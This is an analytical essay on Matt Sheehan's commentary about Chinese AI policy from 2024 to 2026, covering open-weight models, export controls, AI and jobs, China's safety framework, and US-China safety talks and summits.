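Sheehan's comparison with the United States holds up, but the details have changed quickly. By July 2026 DeepSeek, his main example of a company that could fund itself, was partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. They also found central and local governments seeking stakes in startups. Firms often resisted because state ownership can hurt them abroad, which is a different reason from the one Sheehan gave. Chinese cities were also competing to reward AI companies, and Beijing's city government was handing out vouchers for compute, according to another Lawfare article, published in June. Vouchers and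 office space help companies, but they are worth far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Sheehan said OpenAI was taking in from investors.

### Alibaba and open weights

Shao's last policy question was about open-weight models. Alibaba had begun keeping its most powerful models closed, and she asked whether the government was behind it. Sheehan said he had seen "little tidbits" of official concern about open models but nothing he would call a shift. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 had described how a flaw in one open model could spread to everything built on it. But he thought Alibaba had made a business decision, because giving away models that cost so much to build is hard to sustain.

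He also thought openness had been useful at a particular stage. American companies might never have tried Alibaba's Qwen models if doing so had meant signing a contract with Alibaba and worrying about their data going to China. Once those companies trusted the models, Alibaba would have less reason to give them away. He said he wasn't the expert on this and recommended two other writers.

He seems to have been right about Alibaba. Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no pressure to close their models and that Alibaba's choice was commercial. Webster agreed, pointing out that Alibaba, unlike the startups, has a huge cloud business that a closed model can bring customers to. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its top models and asked outside firms that host them for a share of revenue. It would have had trouble doing that if it had been under orders to close its models.

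In July 2026, however, within three months of the interview, Reuters reported that commerce ministry officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, open or closed. The limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect, according to a summary of the report, *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

Later that month Xi gave his first speech at the World AI Conference and called on countries to "encourage open source". Schaefer took this to mean that China did not intend to retreat from open models, although she expected much more regulation. Sheehan was more cautious in his newsletter. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) noted that China had used very similar words in 2023, so Xi was restating existing policy. He would have expected stronger wording if Beijing were fully committed,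 since open models are China's best selling point abroad. Xi also ended with a saying about adapting to circumstances, which Sheehan read as a hint that the plan could change.

His caution was justified on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a draft described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Companies would need permission to transfer restricted technology or run it on servers abroad, though the procedure would be simpler for open-source releases. The controls would not cover technology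 that is already public.

So far Beijing has used the new system to allow models to be released abroad. Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). An account linked to state television said companies could keep selling as usual, Stan reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available to download that month.

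Sheehan told Shao only that he hadn't seen a shift yet, which was a fair description of April 2026. As a forecast, it would have missed the October proposal, which would give officials a formal way to stop a future release. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

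## Jobs, AI safety and talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Sheehan asked American and Chinese AI policy experts to rank a list of risks by how much each one worried them. The list included existential risk, military AI and privacy. The Chinese group put job losses second to last. Sheehan said the list had seven risks on Differentiated Understanding, but about eight on the Center for Humane Technology's show. The exercise was informal, and he didn't say how many people took part.

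He thought the Chinese experts were drawing on the experience of the 1990s, when China dismantled much of its state-owned sector. Millions of people lost their jobs, but the economy kept growing and the country came out basically okay. The experts seemed confident that fast growth would solve the problem of job losses again.

### How jobs became a worry

From early 2025, some of the same people told Sheehan that they had changed their minds and that others in Chinese policy circles were changing theirs. When he described this to Tristan Harris late that year, he called his evidence partly anecdotal and any effect on policy speculative. By April 2026, he was telling Grace Shao that this shift was maybe the biggest change in how China saw the risks of AI.

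A couple of Sheehan's Chinese contacts traced the change to a dispute in Wuhan that he had missed at the time. He admitted to Shao that the story "sounds like nothing". Baidu was rolling out driverless taxis across the city when a taxi company published an open letter complaining that ride-hailing platforms and driverless cars were destroying drivers' livelihoods. A few days later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, apparently without causing serious injury, and people began arguing online about whether AI would take their jobs.

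The claim about Wuhan resembles Sheehan's account of the delivery riders, in which an online outcry led to a clause in a regulation. He could trace the riders' complaint through dated documents, but the Wuhan claim depends on what a few people told him.

Selina Xu, his fellow guest on Harris's show, had heard from a government adviser about field research in Wuhan in which taxi drivers said they looked forward to working fewer hours. She found policymakers and experts strangely positive about AI and "slightly blase" about unemployment, although young people were already struggling to find work. Sheehan replied that this had been true a year or two earlier but that the mood had since changed.

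Neither of them had a survey to settle it. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) gives Sheehan some support. It describes a growing group of AI skeptics in Chinese media, policy, academic and scientific circles, whose concerns include effects on labor. But that group could be growing while most advisers stay relaxed.

The authorities' actions are better evidence. Sheehan told Shao that over the past year, labor mediation bodies under the human resources ministry had declared that replacing someone with AI is not a lawful reason to fire them. Workers dismissed on that ground must be given their jobs back, and the biggest state media outlets repeated the message. He called this perhaps the most concrete step so far, but he didn't know whether it would work. Shao described it as a superficial guardrail. Employers can give a different reason for a dismissal, and the rulings don't help graduates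 who can't get hired.

Officials have also tried to calm people down. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, the newsletter piece behind much of the interview, Sheehan wrote that the party was increasingly worried about public anxiety. A state media article, which he thought was in *Science and Technology Daily*, prompted him to write the piece. It argued that anxiety about AI must be kept under control, just as AI itself must. OpenClaw, an AI agent that had become a craze in China, had set off a wave of posts warning that people without one would be left behind. Sheehan said the government was telling platforms to tone such posts down.

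The trend is harder to interpret because officials are paying attention to public opinion as well as unemployment, and a government could do a lot about public opinion without protecting anyone's job.

### Who would lose their jobs

Shao doubted that the worry extended far beyond an educated elite. She put knowledge workers at about 30% of the Chinese workforce. Many other people work in factories or services, or run small businesses with few written processes, where a deal may depend on a look or a gesture. She argued that AI would have trouble replacing them because nobody has written down what they do.

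Sheehan agreed that Chinese businesses were less digitized than American ones. But the dispute that had alarmed officials was about taxi drivers, who are not knowledge workers. He guessed that a larger share of people in China than in the United States drive cars or scooters for a living, so driverless vehicles could threaten many of the workers Shao thought were safe.

He also thought knowledge workers mattered politically out of proportion to their numbers. They live in cities, where unrest is most dangerous to the party, and they lead discussion online. Some of the protest movements the party feared most started among students at elite schools. An official at the NDRC, the planning ministry, probably has relatives whose office jobs are exposed to AI. Sheehan had heard that the NDRC was among the bodies most concerned about employment.

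Shao's argument is still persuasive about how quickly jobs will disappear, but it is a much weaker reason for the government to relax.

Sheehan had once believed a version of it himself. When he first looked closely at AI and jobs in 2017, he wasn't very worried, because the economy had so much friction and an AI system that can do a task doesn't necessarily take anyone's job. He told Shao that he had changed his mind over the previous 12 to 18 months because of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He had expected them to keep hitting roadblocks online, but they turned out to run more smoothly and to be relentless about getting past obstacles.

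China's plans offer retraining as one answer to job losses from AI. Sheehan liked the emphasis on lifelong learning but doubted that 500 million people could stay a step ahead of AI, and he compared the idea to American promises to teach coal miners to code. He also didn't expect China to support displaced workers with generous welfare. He told Harris that China's safety net was worse than America's and that Xi, according to good reporting, thinks redistributive welfare makes people lazy. Meanwhile, Beijing was still pushing automation as fast as it could. Sheehan admitted that this wasn't a totally coherent strategy.

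### Human-like AI and the next phase of regulation

In April 2026 regulators finalized a rule on "anthropomorphic" AI, or systems that behave like a person. It covers AI companions and may cover ordinary chatbots that people treat as friends. Sheehan told Shao that the rule includes protections against self-harm and addiction for everyone, with extra protections for children and the elderly. Parents have to give permission and can limit how a child uses the system.

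On ChinaTalk in May, he placed this rule in a sequence he called "control, harness, govern". The party first controls a new technology's effect on public speech, then uses the technology to upgrade the economy, and later deals with wider social effects. He said the internet had gone through all three stages and AI was just entering the third. Julian Gewirtz, the former White House official on the same episode, thought a broader crackdown on AI companies was bound to come, as it had for the internet giants.

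The sequence explains why rules on AI companions followed rules on deepfakes, but it doesn't show whether Beijing will regulate the dangers that most concern American AI safety researchers.

### What *anquan* means

In Washington, "AI safety" usually means preventing large-scale harm from very capable AI systems, including those that escape human control. The Chinese word *anquan* is much broader. Combined with the word for "network", it means cybersecurity, and in AI policy it long referred mainly to political stability and acceptable content. Sheehan told Shao that it would be naive to read every *anquan* in a Chinese document as a sign that Beijing shares American fears.

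The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted. In an interview with Alex Colville of the China Media Project, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan pointed to a decision from that year's Third Plenum, a major party meeting, which called for an AI safety supervision system in a section on public safety. Official explainers grouped AI with large industrial accidents. He said this was the first time a document at that level had used the term for something other than content. Several of China's most respected computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had been warning about loss of control, but Sheehan could only infer that their warnings were reaching the leadership.

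He was also cautious about the motives. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), published a few weeks earlier, he wrote that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

An April 2025 episode of the CSIS AI Policy Podcast has a separate segment on AI safety, starting at 50:55. Allen's outline describes it as "the changing nature of China's attitude to AI safety" but gives no details of Sheehan's argument.

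### Talk, documents and practice

The 2026 interviews go into much more detail. Sheehan's main evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which two organizations under the CAC, China's internet regulator, published in the fall of 2024 and revised a year later. It describes how they see the risks of AI and how technical standards might reduce them.

He told ChinaTalk that the 2024 version was very high-level and had little on AI safety in the American sense. The 2025 version gave more space to misuse and loss of control. On jobs, the 2024 version offered what he called hand-waving about social relations, while the 2025 version, as he remembered it, warned that labor could lose value relative to capital. He asked people involved what the new safety passages meant for policy. In September 2025 they told him, roughly, that the issue was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about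 it".

Sheehan separates three levels of commitment: people talk about a risk, officials write it into documents, and regulators or companies act on it. He saw large increases at the first two levels and little at the third. In April 2026 China had no binding rules requiring safeguards against catastrophic risks, and he was pretty confident that Chinese companies tested for such risks far less thoroughly than the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

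He gave two explanations. A company that is behind expects others to encounter the dangers of the most advanced models first. Chinese companies also spend so much effort on compulsory tests, mostly of content, that they add few voluntary ones. American companies had faced few compulsory tests and put their effort into voluntary ones.

Some preparation for the third level had begun. Early in 2026 China set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Lab. The research group Concordia AI also found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column reprinted by Jewish World Review. Papers and working groups can lead to better testing, but much more would be needed before a lab held back a dangerous model.

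Sheehan was less convincing about why Chinese experts worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. On ChinaTalk he suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans see their country as a target for terrorists from all over the world, while the Chinese government doesn't see China that way. Gewirtz and Schneider called it a bad take. Gewirtz said the party under Xi plans for the worst case more than any regime he could think of, and Schneider brought up Beijing's fear of foreign extremists in Xinjiang. Sheehan then narrowed the claim to foreign non-state groups, since the party's paranoia is mostly about the United States.

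The narrower version is more plausible, but nobody produced evidence for it. Gewirtz sensibly suggested checking whether people in Japan, where a cult attacked with sarin gas, worry more about such uses of AI. He also offered a simpler explanation, that Chinese officials had assumed AI wouldn't add much to what attackers could already do.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan based his proposal for the two countries on low expectations. He described a range of outcomes to Harris. At one end, the United States and China sign a binding agreement not to build dangerous superintelligence, and each writes it into domestic law. At the other end, each assumes that the other has no guardrails and drops its own to win. He considered a binding agreement unrealistic for now because the two national security establishments distrust each other so deeply that either would treat a promise from the other as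 a trick.

Sheehan describes a middle path he calls "AI safety in parallel," in which China and the United States each regulate AI because they find the risks unacceptable, whatever the other does. Their experts and officials meet to explain what they are doing, and when one side finds a good way to test or control a model, it may share it. If both eventually have powerful systems and working rules at home, they might be close enough to sign a treaty.

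The model for sharing was a Cold War example that Harris had raised, the locks that stop nuclear weapons from being fired by accident or without authorization. For AI, Sheehan wanted working-level talks on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Such talks are delicate because learning to test for a capability can help someone build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), his fullest statement of the idea, he gave the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which he considered a trade worth making. He added that the United States could learn from China's registration and testing system without copying its censorship.

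Many of his listeners suspect that China would bluff, talking about safety to slow the Americans down. Sheehan told Shao that this was a legitimate concern and that nobody should take anyone's word for it. He judges the other side by how much its officials have to say. Officials who can only repeat slogans about keeping humans in control probably haven't thought about the problem, while those who can explain how a particular rule is supposed to reduce a particular risk have at least been working on it. He says this gives confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions.

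This is a good way to catch a lazy bluff but not much use against a skilled one, because an official can understand and describe a test that the labs never run. Sheehan concedes that a good conversation doesn't guarantee action and has to be combined with an analysis of the other side's interests.

The importance of the objection depends on the purpose of the talks. If an American testing method makes Chinese models safer, both countries benefit even if some Chinese officials are insincere. But Sheehan also wants the talks to stop each side from assuming the worst and racing harder. That works only if each side believes some of what the other says, so this part of the plan needs more trust than he allows for.

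His one firm condition in the essay was that China must not use the talks to trade more safety for looser chip controls. If Chinese officials wanted only that trade, he wrote, Americans should walk away. He argued that safety takes sustained effort, and that a government that treats it as a concession will do it badly.

Others think Sheehan aims too low. Xu told Harris that a treaty was "very possible", though perhaps not under this administration. She had observed the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, where leading scientists from both countries readily agreed on risks such as loss of control. She said the hard part was getting the companies that build the models to agree. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which also wouldn't require trust. Sheehan's case against a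 treaty is largely about distrust, so it doesn't answer a proposal designed for governments that distrust each other. He would need to show that the brakes couldn't be enforced. He does, however, call binding agreements a bonus and admit that his own approach might not be enough.

On 29 May 2026, Sheehan spoke with Kyle Chan on the High Capacity podcast about realistic US-China talks, hotlines, autonomous weapons and how open-source AI might complicate safety talks. The show notes list these topics but not his conclusions.

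### The summits of 2026

Before President Trump went to Beijing in May, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had "pretty low expectations" of anything tangible. He didn't expect a grand bargain, or a hotline that the two governments would pick up as soon as something went wrong. The Trump administration had mocked AI safety until that spring, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. It seemed to Sheehan that Washington was now the side pushing the topic.

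The two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials saw the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is close to Sheehan's case for talking. By September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was urging officials to discuss slowing AI development at a dialogue expected that month.

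Xi came to Washington later in the month. Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that Trump's team announced an AI dialogue and a hotline beforehand, but the leaders' meeting added no details. The hotline may have been little more than an understanding that the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier would answer their phones. Prescott cited a WIRED report that Trump hadn't approved a more formal version and China hadn't clearly agreed to it.

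Prescott called the summit a possible "fatal blunder", but its thin result was about what Sheehan had forecast in May. The talks also continued. In late November Brookings held an event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents.

The bigger problem for Sheehan's approach was domestic policy, where he had said the most important decisions would be made. Two days before the state dinner, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. His administration had put dramatic restrictions on the release of an Anthropic model that summer, then quickly lifted them. Safety in parallel doesn't require a treaty, but it does require both governments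 to regulate AI for their own reasons, and in September Trump was saying he wouldn't.

### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. He also called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether.

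In their November article, Sheehan and Zhuang argued that this was a misreading. The official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China and barely mentioned slowing down. Technologists and policy people outside the official system were mostly skeptical of a slowdown, doubting either the motives of the Americans proposing it or its chances of working. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about advanced AI and interested in a slowdown as one response.

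The episode supports Sheehan's rule of keeping chips out of safety talks, though he wrote it to stop China from asking for looser controls. Amodei asked for tighter controls instead, which gave Beijing an easy reason to treat the whole proposal as containment. Sheehan and Zhuang's evidence of private interest is harder to assess because it comes from conversations with people they don't name. They were careful not to overstate it, writing that the wider Chinese technical and policy community was "in no way embracing pacing".
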